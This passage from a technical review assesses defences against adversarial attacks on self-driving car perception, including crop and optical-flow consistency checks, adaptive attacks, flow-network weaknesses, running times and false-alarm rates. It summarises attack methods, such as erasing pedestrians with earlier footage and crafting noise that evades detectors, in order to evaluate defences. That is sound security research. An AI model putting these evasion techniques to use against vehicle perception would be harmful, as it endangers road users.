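Their results do suggest another approach, which is to run a second detector and compare the boxes. A pattern optimised for one detector hardly affected the others. For example, one that shifted the box by 0.68 metres on BEVDet shifted it by 0.01 and 0.05 metres on two other detectors. For the same 1.9-metre vehicle, a 0.68-metre disagreement gives an IoU of 0.47, just below the usual cut-off of 0.5. The comparison might therefore expose the attack by the third frame, provided that the two detectors' boxes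 normally differ by much less than 0.68 metres.

### Objects removed with earlier footage

*Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (Hasan, Salek and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that removes the object from the image itself. The attack finds each pedestrian with an object detector, searches earlier frames for the most recent one in which nothing occupied that part of the image, pastes in the background from that frame, and blends the edges. The attacker needs access to the video before it reaches the perception model.

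This study used cameras at an intersection in South Carolina, so its results are not from driving video. With YOLO as the detector, the attack removed 98% of pedestrian detections at 720p and 91% at 1080p. Three forensic tools for finding edited images did no better than guessing, with AUCs between 38% and 56%.

A crop check would probably do no better. It relies on an attack making the model's predictions disagree between overlapping crops. The altered frame, though false, is an ordinary picture of an empty crossing, so the model reads it correctly and its predictions on any two overlapping crops should agree. A second model or a measure of uncertainty would probably miss the change too, unless the blended edges happen to affect their outputs.

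A flow check may detect an attack that hides a pedestrian if the pedestrian was in the video before the attack began, because the pseudo frame then contains a pedestrian who is missing from the current frame. If the attack was already running when the pedestrian arrived, the pedestrian is missing from every frame being compared, so there is no discrepancy to detect.

Hasan and colleagues sampled one frame every two seconds, so the pasted background was at least two seconds old. They did not examine continuous video, and nobody knows how much the background would flicker at full frame rate. Such flicker might reveal the attack. The attack would also be harder from a moving car, because the old background would no longer line up with the current frame. The attacker would have to warp it into place and would face the same problems with hidden areas and lighting changes as anyone who builds a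 flow check.

### Projected light, blur and stripes

Temporal checks are well suited to brief projections, which have clean frames before and after them. At 17 frames a second, a 0.2-second flash affects three or four frames. If each frame is compared with the previous five, even the fourth attacked frame is compared with two clean ones. If the flash adds a false pedestrian, AdvIT's box score does not drop when the pedestrian appears, because extra boxes do not affect it. The score should drop when the flash ends, because the pseudo frames then contain a pedestrian that the current frame lacks. The alarm would come on a clean frame after the attack, possibly when the car had already braked.

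A projection that stays on, like the one used on a stop sign in SLAP, behaves more like a patch. No published work has tested the crop check on either kind.

Blur did the most consistent damage in Sahu and colleagues' simulations. When it affected every frame, Transfuser's driving score fell from 100 to 0.1 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5. But blur is not tuned to the model, so it gives the crop check little to detect. Xiao and colleagues' blur baseline is indirect evidence for this, because it worked by exploiting the fact that blurring a clean frame changed the model's output much less than blurring an attacked one. Two crops of an evenly blurred street should therefore agree fairly well. This is only a rough guide, since sound may blur a real camera's image more strongly or in one direction.

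A flow check should detect the change from sharp frames to blurred ones, but it should stop detecting the attack once all the earlier frames are blurred too. In practice, a simple measure of sharpness detects blurring better.

Coloured stripes from radio interference look more promising for the flow check. Warping moves the previous frame's stripes along with the street, while the interference determines where the new ones appear. If the stripes change position from frame to frame, the two outputs could disagree throughout the attack. If the stripes stay in the same place and the car is standing still, the old and new stripes coincide. AD² detected all the blur, stripes and ghost-object noise in its test, but it had been trained on all three.

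### Detectors that need only one frame

Several of these gaps come from the need for a clean earlier frame. Two kinds of detector don't need one, and researchers have tested them on the same datasets as the crop check.

Maag and colleagues measure how unsure a segmentation model is. For each pixel z, they compute the entropy of the class probabilities p, scaled so that it runs from 0 to 1:

E(z) = −(1 / log C) Σ p(y) log p(y), summed over the classes y,

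where C is the number of classes. With 19 classes, a pixel split evenly between road and sidewalk has an entropy of 0.24, and one that is 99% road and 1% sidewalk has 0.02. They also compute two simpler measures from the highest and second-highest probabilities. They average all three over the image and add the mean probability of each class, which gives 22 numbers per Cityscapes image. A small classifier then decides whether the image is clean.

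Some of the classifiers tested learned only from clean images, and others also learned from one weak attack that was not part of the test. The best accuracy, averaged over all attacks and five segmentation models, was 89.36%. This figure is somewhat optimistic because it uses whichever threshold worked best on the test images. The detector did poorly on untargeted I-FGSM, where the segmentation model was wrong but confident, and it generally did worse on transformers.

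Maag and colleagues tested their detector on a much wider range of attacks than were used for the crop check, so its lower average does not show that it is worse. Its result for deleted classes looks far better than the crop check's 50% to 61% for erased vehicles and people, but Maag and colleagues let the noise cover the whole image, while Nakka and Salzmann confined it to the background. A fair comparison would run both detectors on the same attacked images.

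*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, from August 2026, compares the outputs of an object detector and an instance segmentation model. On 1,000 BDD100K images, all 30 pairs of models had an AUC above 85%, and the best reached 99.9%. For one pair, the average agreement was 0.91 on clean images, 0.10 when noise targeted the detector, and 0.06 when it targeted the segmentation model.

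Surprisingly, the best pairs were the most similar ones, because noise that damaged both models made each predict a different set of false objects. When the models differed more, the second often kept working, and its predictions matched those the first still got right. Pairs with Mask2Former, a transformer, also did worse because it predicted many false objects on clean images.

Stronger noise was easier to detect, the opposite of what happened with AdvIT's box score. Missing the weakest noise matters little, because at one grey level out of 255 it lowered the mAP of the Faster R-CNN object detector only from 30.2 to 28.4. At 16 grey levels, the mAP fell to 0.18.

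As with the crop check, these attacks wreck the whole output. Suppose both models find the same ten objects, and an attack hides one pedestrian from the first model. The shares of matched objects are 9/9 and 9/10, so the score falls from 1.00 to 0.95. This is still above the clean average of 0.91 for the pair described above, and the paper warns that even a threshold of 0.75 would cause false alarms. A car could instead check each unmatched object separately, but it would have to handle every ordinary disagreement between the two models.

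The paper also describes one road test, in which a car with a front camera drove towards a printed stop sign with an adversarial pattern, starting 50 metres away. At 25 and 20 metres, the object detector missed the sign but the segmentation model found it, so the check raised an alarm. This result is encouraging, but the test used only one sign, which was designed to fool only one of the two models.

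### Coverage by perturbation and check

In this table, "measured" means someone has published a test on driving images, in simulation or on a road. "Reasoned" means there is no such test, but we can predict the result fairly clearly from how the check works. "Untested" means there is no published test and no clear prediction.

| Perturbation | Crop check | Flow check | Prediction comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
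| Noise computed per frame, whole output changed | Measured: AUC 89–100% with 50 pairs | Measured: AUC 100%, probably on Cityscapes | Reasoned: flags the start, and later frames if the wrong outputs vary |
| Noise computed per frame, a few objects erased | Measured: AUC 50–61% with noise in the background only | Untested | Reasoned: a small change at the start, easily missed |
| Universal noise | Untested | Reasoned: missed when the car stands still, uncertain when it moves | Reasoned: start only |
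| Adversarial patch that hides objects or spoils the output | Measured: AUC 65% on one network | Reasoned: first few frames only | Measured: ADAV detects 95% of frames with large patches, 52% with small ones |
| Displayed or projected pattern that changes an object's class | Untested | Reasoned: missed by AdvIT's box score if the box stays the same | Measured: PercepGuard detects 43 of 45 attacks |
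| Brief projection that adds an object | Untested | Reasoned: flagged by AdvIT's box score only when it ends | Reasoned: start and end |
| Blur | Reasoned: probably missed | Reasoned: start only | Measured for AD² only, in CARLA: all detected |
| Coloured stripes | Untested | Reasoned: flagged repeatedly if the stripes move | Measured for AD² only, in CARLA: all detected |
| Camouflage that shifts a box gradually | Untested | Reasoned: missed | Reasoned: missed |
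| Object removed with earlier footage | Reasoned: missed | Reasoned: start at most | Reasoned: start at most |

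## Testing against attackers who know the check

Most attackers in the tests described so far targeted only the perception model and ignored the detector. A real attacker may know about both, since anyone can buy a car and study its software. In their crop-check work, Xiao and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule of cryptography that a system must stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They therefore also ran an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of both the perception model and the detector.

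Defences have a poor record against such attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences, all from one machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed they would withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Its attacks broke six completely and one partly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) states that other researchers quickly refute most papers that propose a defence.

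Designers responded by running adaptive tests themselves. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences with such a test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked thirteen recent defences and weakened every one, though most had passed their designers' own adaptive tests. A good result in a designer's own test is therefore fairly weak evidence that a defence works. Nearly all of these defences were for image classification, so their failure does not prove that the crop and flow checks fail too.

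### What a fair test requires

A detector's designer has to show that there is no way past it, because an attacker needs only one. No experiment can show this. A test can show at most that a capable attacker tried hard and failed.

Most attackers use gradients to work out how to change each pixel. A detector can look strong because it makes this calculation useless. Counting matching labels has this effect, because a tiny change to a pixel usually changes no label, so the gradient is zero. A fair test replaces such a step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

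If a check picks new crops at random for every frame, a gradient computed for one crop may be wrong for the next. Athalye and colleagues compute the gradient for many random draws and average the results, a method called expectation over transformation. The random error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so 30 draws leave about 18% of the error of a single draw. Against a defence that randomly resizes and pads each image, their attack cut the classifier's accuracy to 0%.

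The attack must also run for enough steps. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined was 48% accurate against ten-step attacks. Tripling the step size cut its accuracy to 26%, and increasing the number of steps to 250 cut it to 10%. Repeating the attack several times and switching to a different kind of attack reduced it to 0%.

Athalye and colleagues list signs that an attack is too weak to prove anything:

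- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- An attacker without access to the model does better than one with access.
- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the size of the perturbation.
- Random changes fool the model where the attack did not.
- Raising the limit does not make the attack succeed more often.

### The crop check and the blur check

Xiao and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker that tries to force its chosen output on the whole frame and on K random crops of it at the same time, where K is the number of crops the detector uses. They allowed about 300 steps, three times the average for the ordinary attack, and capped the noise at 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 15 grey levels out of 255.

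For the blur check, they put the blur in front of the model as an extra layer, so the attacker could compute gradients through it. The table gives the range of AUC, in per cent, across DAG and Houdini under these adaptive attacks on Cityscapes.

| Check | Model | Hello Kitty target | Single-colour target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blur 0.5 | DRN | 67–78 | 100 |
| Blur 3 | DRN | 0 | 97–100 |
| Blur 5 | DRN | 0 | 71–100 |
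| Blur 0.5 | DLA | 75–81 | 100 |
| Blur 3 | DLA | 24–34 | 100 |
| Blur 5 | DLA | 0 | 95–97 |
| Crops, K = 1 | DRN | 94 | 92–98 |
| Crops, K = 1 | DLA | 99–100 | 99–100 |
| Crops, K = 5, 10 or 50 | Both | 100 | 100 |

An AUC of 0% is worse than guessing and means that every attacked frame agreed with its blurred copy better than any clean frame did. A detector that also flagged unusually high agreement would catch these frames, at least until the attacker aimed for a normal level of agreement.

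The blur check worked much better when the target was a single colour, which may be due to how mIoU is calculated. If an attack turns almost the whole output into one class but leaves a few stray pixels of another, in different places in the two outputs, the stray class has an IoU of zero. This lowers the mean to about 0.5, so the frame still looks suspicious even though the attack has nearly succeeded.

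On BDD100K, the crop check did slightly worse than on Cityscapes. Its AUC under adaptive attack was 89% to 99% with one pair of crops and 93% to 100% with 50 pairs.

### Why the crop result is open to doubt

Xiao and colleagues suggest that the crop check resists attack because there are too many possible crops for an attacker to cover. On a full-size Cityscapes frame, their rule allows about 657,000 positions for the first crop and 961 shifts for the second, or about 630 million pairs.

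But many of these crops are nearly identical. With a grid of about 650 positions, every possible first crop would be within 16 pixels, horizontally and vertically, of a crop on the grid and would share at least 94% of its area. A perturbation that worked on every crop in the grid might well work on the crops in between. Ordinary perturbations, which are not designed to transfer between crops, do not do so reliably even when the crops share 77% to 88% of their area.

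The results for a single pair of crops also suggest that the attack was weak. An attacker who knows the check can use the ordinary attack instead, so a well-designed adaptive attack should never be easier to detect than the ordinary one. On Cityscapes, the adaptive attack was easier to detect in seven of eight settings. In one of them, the AUC rose from 91% to 98%, which is too large an increase to be chance with 500 images. With K = 1, the attacker sees only one random crop per step, so the gradients are probably too noisy to help.

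The results on BDD100K are closer to what one would expect. The adaptive attack lowered the single-pair AUC in four settings, by up to 10 percentage points, left it unchanged in three and raised it in one. In the setting with the lowest result for 50 pairs, the AUC fell from 99% under the ordinary attack to 93% under the adaptive one. Training on more crops could be starting to help the attacker, but the same setting reached 100% when Xiao and colleagues varied the crop size. On Cityscapes, every result with five or more pairs is 100%, so a trend would not be visible.

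The pseudocode for the DAG version of the attack cuts the crops from the original image instead of from the image with the noise added so far, so the attacker would never find out whether the noise works in the crops. If the actual code did the same, the attack in half of the test was much weaker than it should have been. This may be only a misprint. The Houdini version, whose pseudocode does add the noise first, was not much more successful.

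The attacker's goal was also harder than it had to be. Making the labels in every crop form a picture of Hello Kitty means controlling nearly all of them. To pass the check, two crops only have to agree with each other, and the labels they agree on can be correct. Hiding one pedestrian would require even less. Nakka and Salzmann's background noise brought the check's AUC close to 50% without any attempt to evade it.

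No one appears to have published an independent adaptive test of the crop check. The closest test is an attack by Tramèr and colleagues on a detector for speech recognition that uses the same idea. The detector transcribes the first part of a recording by itself and compares the result with the start of the full transcript. In the hardest version, it cuts the recording at a random point between 20% and 80% of its length. The detector's designers had tried three adaptive attacks. These sometimes failed even with no limit on the noise, which is one of the warning signs above.

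Tramèr and colleagues made noise that worked for cuts at 25%, 50% and 75% simultaneously, and it also worked for cuts in between. They fooled both the speech recogniser and the detector every time. The median noise level needed rose only from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536, so random cuts gave almost no protection. The crop check could be harder to beat, because crops vary in two directions instead of one and a street scene has far more labels than a sentence has letters. Even so, the audio result is a strong reason not to rely on randomness alone.

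A convincing retest would include both small changes to the scene and complete repaints, and would run the attack until more steps stopped improving it. It would also raise the noise limit until the attack succeeded. Xiao and colleagues chose their limit because stronger noise is plainly visible, but Man and colleagues point out that visibility matters little in a car.

### AdvIT's adaptive test

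For AdvIT, the adaptive attacker looks for a perturbation that produces the chosen output on both the current frame and all k pseudo frames. Xiao and colleagues averaged over 30 samples of the random noise that AdvIT adds to the flow, and allowed each attack up to 1,000 steps. Their flow estimator, FlowNet, is differentiable, so the attacker could compute gradients through the whole check. They report that the detection rate stayed almost the same.

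This design is better than the crop test's, because 30 samples per step give a much steadier gradient than one. However, the attacker changes only the current frame, so they can influence a pseudo frame only through the flow, by moving old pixels to new places. Making the letters "ICCV 2019" appear in the output this way would be extremely difficult. If the adaptive test used the same whole-scene targets as the ordinary one, the good result is not surprising.

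An attacker on the link between camera and computer could alter every frame and design the noise for all of them together, instead of separately for each frame as in the ordinary tests. The obvious next test of AdvIT is to use noise designed to survive warping, but no such test seems to have been published. Removing one pedestrian would also require rearranging far fewer pixels than rewriting a whole scene.

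Xiao and colleagues also found that noise designed against one flow estimator rarely works against another, so a car could run two estimators or choose one at random for each frame. But *Consistent Semantic Attacks on Optical Flow* (Koren, 2022) tested five leading flow methods with attacks that corrupt the flow of a chosen object while keeping the rest of the flow field consistent. These attacks transferred much better to models the attacker could not access, and they were harder to detect. Ranjan and colleagues found that one adversarial patch worked on every flow network that was vulnerable at all.

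### The flow estimator as a target

An attacker can exploit a weak flow estimator in two ways. They can corrupt the flow on clean frames so that the outputs disagree, and someone may switch the check off after enough false alarms. They might also be able to make the outputs agree on attacked frames by controlling the flow there, but this is much harder.

Ranjan and colleagues showed that a patch covering less than 1% of the image can corrupt the estimated flow far beyond the patch, and they placed a printed version in real scenes. The patch often erased the motion of objects completely from the estimated flow. A flow check would then have the same problem as when the car is stationary, where the attacker's noise survives warping.

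*Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (Schrodi, Saikia and Brox, 2022) traces the weakness to the aperture problem. A repetitive pattern, such as a row of stripes, looks the same through a small window after it shifts by one stripe, so its true motion is ambiguous. FlowNetC, the most vulnerable network, matches the two frames using features that each cover only 31 by 31 pixels. Inside a repetitive patch it finds many equally good matches, and later layers spread the resulting errors to the surrounding area. When Schrodi and colleagues replaced the output of the matching step with the output from an unattacked image, the error fell from 26.0 to 12.7 pixels, close to normal.

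To confirm this, they drew a striped patch by hand, without optimising it against any network. The table gives the average error on KITTI, which is the distance in pixels between the estimated and true flow, for a patch covering 2.1% of the image. The last two columns are for a typical patch position and the most harmful one.

| Network | No patch | Typical position | Worst position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
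| FlowNetC | 11.5 | 23.4 | 46.1 |
| FlowNetC, repaired | 10.0 | 9.6 | 13.1 |
| FlowNet2 | 10.1 | 12.1 | 21.6 |
| PWC-Net | 12.6 | 12.0 | 16.9 |
| RAFT | 5.9 | 5.5 | 8.7 |

The repair adds layers before the matching step, which widen the window to 103 pixels, and uses a better training procedure. Schrodi and colleagues made RAFT more vulnerable by giving it the early layers of FlowNetC and removing its separate context encoder, which raised its worst-case error from 8.7 to 19.1 pixels. AdvIT's supplement cites FlowNet2, which is moderately vulnerable, so a newer estimator would be a better choice for rebuilding the check.

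With access to the images and the network's weights, Schrodi and colleagues could use faint noise over the whole frame to make flow networks output any flow they liked, including one shaped like the number 42. Universal noise, a single pattern added to every image, had little effect unless it was strong. They conclude that flow networks are robust as long as the attacker cannot access the image stream. But most tests of crop and flow checks assume the attacker has that access, and a builder cannot count on the flow being right against such an attacker.

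### Cleaning the frames first

A builder might try to protect the flow estimator by removing suspicious patches from the image. *Detection Defenses* (Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2023) tested two methods that look for areas of high contrast. Local gradient smoothing, one of the defences in Mu's comparison, darkens these areas, while inpainting with Laplacian prior fills them in from their surroundings.

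Smoothing and inpainting both made the flow less accurate on clean KITTI frames for all seven networks. RAFT's average error more than doubled, from 0.63 pixels to 1.42 with smoothing and 1.36 with inpainting.

Smoothing and inpainting also made every network except FlowNetC less robust, measured by how much a patch changes the flow outside its own area. For RAFT, an ordinary patch changed the flow by 0.33 pixels without a defence and by 1.45 with smoothing. For FlowNetC, smoothing reduced the change from 74 pixels to 4, but a patch designed with knowledge of the smoothing brought it back up to 23. A patch designed with knowledge of the inpainting brought it back up to 55.

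On a clean frame, the defences remove harmless detail across the whole image, which makes the flow less accurate. When a high-contrast patch is present, the filter acts mainly on the patch and leaves more of the remaining detail intact, so the flow elsewhere improves and therefore changes. Scheurer and colleagues confirmed this with a plain checkerboard, which changed RAFT's flow by only 0.19 pixels without a defence but by 1.45 with smoothing. Much of the apparent loss of robustness is thus damage to clean frames. That damage is still a problem for a flow check, because nearly all the frames it processes are clean, so a robust estimator working on unfiltered images looks like the better choice.

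### Tests of newer flow networks and attacks

In the tests by Scheurer and colleagues, RAFT and two newer networks, GMA and FlowFormer, resisted patches best without a defense. There is less evidence on other attacks. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) includes a test on optical flow, but the attack had only ten steps, which was far too few in the example from Tramèr and colleagues. *Towards Dependable Optical Flow* (2024) lists FlowBench as a benchmark that covers adversarial attacks, but not pairs of frames with different damage. A flow check receives such a pair when an attacked frame follows a clean one.

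In *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026) attack driving models by disrupting the coherence between frames. An optical flow check might detect this disruption, but they did not test one.

*Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (You, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack with infrared light, which people cannot see but many cameras record. The researchers fixed nine lamps to a plastic plate, moved it along a track in front of a camera and varied the lamps' brightness from frame to frame. This breaks the constant-brightness assumption, and it impaired the estimated flow under different lighting conditions and speeds. The camera stood still, so the result may not apply to a moving car. On a real road, lamps like these would more likely cause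 false alarms than hide an attack, because a badly warped vehicle should make the two outputs disagree.

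## Costs in computing time and false alarms

At 30 frames a second, a camera produces a new frame every 33 milliseconds. The perception model already uses part of that time, and a check for adversarial frames usually has to run on the same processor. False alarms also matter because the car has to respond to each one.

### What each check adds

Let M be the time the perception model takes to process a full frame, F the time to estimate the optical flow between two frames, W the time to warp one frame, and B the time to backpropagate through the model to get a gradient. For the crop check, c is the share of the frame's pixels in one crop.

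| Check | Added time per frame |
| --- | --- |
| Crop check with K pairs | 2K × c × M |
| Flow check with k earlier frames | k × (F + W + M) |
| Comparison of warped labels | F + W |
| Direct comparison of outputs (ADAV), no alarm | almost nothing |
| ADAV after an alarm | B + M |

The table leaves out the scoring, which is only counting or subtraction. If each of YOLOv5's 25,200 candidate boxes comes with 15 numbers, ADAV does 378,000 subtractions, while one run of the model takes billions of multiplications. Among the alternatives, comparing two models takes one run of the second model, and the uncertainty detector by Maag and colleagues needs no extra run.

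In the crop check, each 512-by-512-pixel crop contains one eighth of the pixels in a 2048-by-1024 Cityscapes frame. If computing time scales with the number of pixels, running the model on a pair of crops takes a quarter as long as running it on the full frame. The table also lists the time in milliseconds for a hypothetical model that takes 20 milliseconds per Cityscapes frame, and the computing time for BDD100K's smaller 720p frames.

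| Pairs (K) | Full-frame runs added, Cityscapes | Time added if M = 20 ms | Full-frame runs added, BDD100K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 | 5 ms | 0.57 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 25 ms | 2.8 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 50 ms | 5.7 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 250 ms | 28 |

With five pairs, the model and the check together take 45 milliseconds per frame, which is too slow for video at 30 frames a second. Checking fifty pairs on every frame is not feasible, and it would have little benefit because five pairs detected whole-scene attacks almost as well.

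It is fair to assume that computing time scales with the number of pixels for convolutional models, though small crops may leave part of a graphics processor (GPU) idle unless it processes them as one batch. For a plain transformer, the estimate is probably too high, because the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the number of pixels.

A builder could also avoid some repeated work, since the two crops of a pair share most of their pixels. *Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) does something similar in Themis, a defence against adversarial patches. Themis blanks out suspicious regions one at a time and reruns the object detector each time, recomputing only the blanked region and a margin around it. In simulations of a custom chip, this cut the time for the repeated runs by 53% on average,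 from 29% for one detector to 74% for another. The crop check could similarly reuse results from the early layers, but not from the later ones, which gather context from further away, because the check works by changing that context.

On Cityscapes, the flow check with one earlier frame takes as much computing time as checking four pairs of crops, plus the time to compute the flow and do the warping. Using five earlier frames takes five times as long in total. In the tests by Xiao and colleagues, the extra frames mainly helped object detection under strong noise.

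### Published running times

The crop-check paper gives no running times. The table shows the published figures for three other detectors.

| Detector | Time | Hardware | What the time covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvIT | 30 to 400 ms | Not given with the figure | Detection, without a breakdown |
| ADAV, clean video | 17.9 ms (56 frames a second) | T4, a data-centre GPU | Object detector and defence |
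| ADAV, attacked video | 50 ms (20 frames a second) | T4 | Object detector and defence |
| AD² | 0.16 ms | Quadro RTX 5000, a workstation GPU | The attack detector alone, for one set of six images |

Xiao and colleagues describe AdvIT as real-time, but only the shortest times in their range fit between two frames, and then only if the check runs on a dedicated processor. At the longest time, 12 new frames arrive before the check finishes one, and a car at 50 km/h travels 5.6 metres. The range covers four tasks, and the abstract doesn't list times by task or value of k, so a builder can't tell how long checking segmentation would take.

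ADAV's figures are easier to use because Mu also timed the object detector without a defence. It ran at 63 frames a second, or 15.9 milliseconds per frame. ADAV adds only 2 milliseconds on clean video, and local gradient smoothing adds nearly 13. Under attack, when the car most needs up-to-date detections, ADAV is slower than the camera and can process only two of every three frames.

The 0.16 milliseconds reported for AD² looks negligible, but Sahu and colleagues don't give the batch size. A GPU often needs longer than that just to launch the steps of a small network, so the figure is probably an average over many sets of images processed at once. A car has to process each set as it arrives. Even if that took ten times as long, AD² would need only 1.6 milliseconds per set. It has 1.1 million parameters, compared with 23.5 million for CyberDet, which took 0.26 milliseconds in the same test.

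None of these times come from a car's computer, which could be much slower. *AurigaNet* (2026) presents a driving perception network that runs at 217 frames a second on an RTX 4080, a desktop GPU, and at about 5 on a Jetson Orin NX, a small embedded board. The hardware doesn't explain all of the difference, because the embedded figure covers the whole process and the desktop figure covers only the network. Still, perception takes the board about 200 milliseconds a frame, which leaves no time for a check.

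Software also makes a large difference to computing time. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) reports that one run of a fruit detector on a Jetson Orin Nano Super, another small board, took about 29 milliseconds in PyTorch, the usual research software, and 6.2 milliseconds after compilation for the board at half precision. At those speeds, the five model runs of a flow check would take about 145 milliseconds in PyTorch and 31 milliseconds after compilation.

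### Optical flow on small computers

Recent flow networks are fast enough for a flow check on small images. *NeuFlow* (2024) reports around 30 frames a second on a Jetson Orin Nano at its smaller image sizes. *NeuFlow v2* (2024) describes a successor that is 5 to 110 times faster than several networks of comparable accuracy on KITTI. Memory may also be a limit, since one older network crashed on the Orin Nano, which has 8 gigabytes.

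Image size affects computing time most. *Shallow may be better* (2026) presents a network that estimates flow for 99 image pairs a second on a Jetson AGX Orin at 640 by 480 pixels, but only 6.3 at 2560 by 2160. Both rates are between 30 and 35 million pixels a second. At that speed, a full Cityscapes frame would take 60 to 70 milliseconds, a 720p frame 26 to 30, and a half-size Cityscapes frame 15 to 17. However, the network measures the motion of particles in fluids, and road scenes may well need a network that takes more computation because they have large motions and hidden areas.

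A different kind of chip runs neural networks on very little power. *TinyFlow* (Song and Singh, 2026) reports that a flow network called EdgeFlowNet reaches 100 frames a second on a chip that draws about one watt. Accurate flow networks usually warp image features along their current flow estimate and then refine the estimate. These chips follow a fixed plan of calculations, and many can't do the warping because the memory addresses to read depend on the flow. The program then either fails to compile or does the warping on the ordinary processor, which is much slower.

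Song and Singh's network, TinyFlow, avoids warping by comparing the two frames at a fixed set of shifts. A flow check that used TinyFlow would still have to warp the earlier frame to make each pseudo frame, so it would face the same obstacle each time. TinyFlow's output is also fairly coarse, with an average error of 6.3 pixels at 8-bit precision on the clean version of Sintel, an animated benchmark. However, AdvIT tolerated poor pseudo frames when the attack repainted the whole scene.

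### Reusing flow and skipping frames

A car may already compute optical flow for another purpose, such as estimating its own motion. Comparing warped labels would then add only the time needed for warping. Reusing the flow could save a lot of time. *A Background-Agnostic Framework with Adversarial Training for Abnormal Event Detection in Video* (2020) reports that optical flow took 76% of the processing time in a system that looks for unusual events.

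The flow check benefits less, because it still has to run the model on every pseudo frame. With k above 1, it also needs flow from frames further back, but the car probably computes flow only between neighbouring frames. A builder can chain these flows. If a pixel came from 6 pixels to the left in the previous frame, and that point came from 5 pixels further left in the frame before, the total is 11. Chaining reduces the added time from k × (F + W + M) to F + k × (W + M), even if no other system in the car uses the flow. If flow takes 33 milliseconds, as with NeuFlow, and a model run takes 6.2, a check with five earlier frames drops from 196 milliseconds to 64, leaving out the warping. However, errors add up along the chain. NeuFlow also saves time by keeping the features it computed for the previous frame, so it only has to process the new one.

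Checking fewer frames saves more computing time. In tests by Han and colleagues, running Themis on every frame took 3.3 times as long as running the object detector alone. When they checked only every tenth frame and used optical flow to follow the patch through the other nine, processing took 16% to 25% longer than the detector alone. The share of people detected stayed within five percentage points of the share detected when Themis checked every frame. The test videos showed people wearing T-shirts with an adversarial patch, which stays in view for a long time, so finding it a few frames late did little harm.

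A flow check run on every tenth frame would catch a patch only 30% to 40% of the time, because a check that uses five earlier frames flags only about the first three or four frames after the patch starts to work. ADAV's comparison suits sparse checking better because its reference is half a second old, which gives it 15 frames to detect the change.

Brief attacks are even harder to detect. Sahu and colleagues found that noise in every eleventh frame, about twice a second, could cause collisions in simulation. A detector that checked every tenth frame would examine an attacked frame only once in 110 frames, or every 5.5 seconds at the simulator's 20 frames a second. An attacker who knew the schedule could avoid the checked frames, so the car should choose them at random.

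### Setting a threshold on clean video

Xiao and colleagues set the threshold for the crop check at the lowest score in a set of clean images. This guarantees no false alarms on those images, but not on new ones. If the threshold is the lowest of n independent clean scores, the chance that the next clean frame scores even lower is 1/(n + 1). With 500 images, that is about 0.2%, or about 216 false alarms in an hour of video at 30 frames a second (108,000 frames).

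A threshold set at the lowest clean score also depends on a single image, so one badly overexposed frame could lower it so far that many attacks pass. It is more stable to choose a false alarm rate and use the score that matches it. For a rate of 0.1% and 10,000 clean frames, the threshold goes just above the tenth-lowest score. Successive frames are nearly identical, so 10,000 frames from a few drives provide much less information than 10,000 independent frames. The builder should also measure the false alarm rate on drives that were not used to set the threshold.

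A high AUC doesn't guarantee a workable threshold. If a detector ranked 1% of clean frames as more suspicious than every attacked frame and separated the rest perfectly, its AUC would be 99%, but any threshold that caught an attack would also cause at least 1,080 false alarms an hour. If it misranked only 0.5% of clean frames this way, its AUC would round to 100%, and there would still be at least 540 false alarms an hour. A detector that instead ranked 1% of attacked frames as less suspicious than every clean frame would also have an AUC of 99%, but it could catch the other 99% of attacked frames with no false alarms.

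AD² raised no false alarms on 1,780 clean samples from the simulator, but a test of that size is too small to rule out a true rate of up to about 0.17% at 95% confidence. At 20 frames a second, that rate would mean one false alarm every 30 seconds. CyberDet wrongly flagged 2.5% of the same samples, or about one every two seconds.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how the car responds to an alarm. Sahu and colleagues suggest switching to a backup controller that could, for example, park the car safely. Even one false alarm an hour would make that response unusable. ADAV paints over part of the image instead, which does much less damage when the alarm is false.

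Scores for clean frames also vary with driving conditions. A threshold set on daytime video may cause constant false alarms on rainy nights, and a single threshold loose enough for both will miss more attacks by day. Separate thresholds would help, though an attacker could then wait for the conditions with the loosest threshold.

### How often ADAV flags clean frames

Mu doesn't give a false alarm rate for ADAV, but it follows from three figures in the paper. Accuracy a is the share of all frames that ADAV classifies correctly, precision p is the share of flagged frames that really are attacked, and recall r is the share of attacked frames that it flags. If x is the share of test frames that are attacked and f is the false alarm rate, then

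x = (1 − a) / (1 − 2r + r/p)

f = x r (1/p − 1) / (1 − x).

For large patches, ADAV has an accuracy of 88%, a precision of 83% and a recall of 95%. These figures imply that about 49% of the frames are attacked and that ADAV wrongly flags 19% of the clean ones. Out of 1,000 frames, 491 would be attacked and 509 clean, and ADAV would flag 466 of the attacked frames and 96 of the clean ones, or 562 in total.

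The figures for small patches (0.67, 0.71 and 0.52) also give 19%. The two results should match, because the size of a patch can't affect how ADAV treats frames without one. Because the published figures are rounded, the rate could be from about 16% to 22% based on the large patches and 18% to 20% based on the small ones. At 30 frames a second, 19% means more than five false alarms every second.

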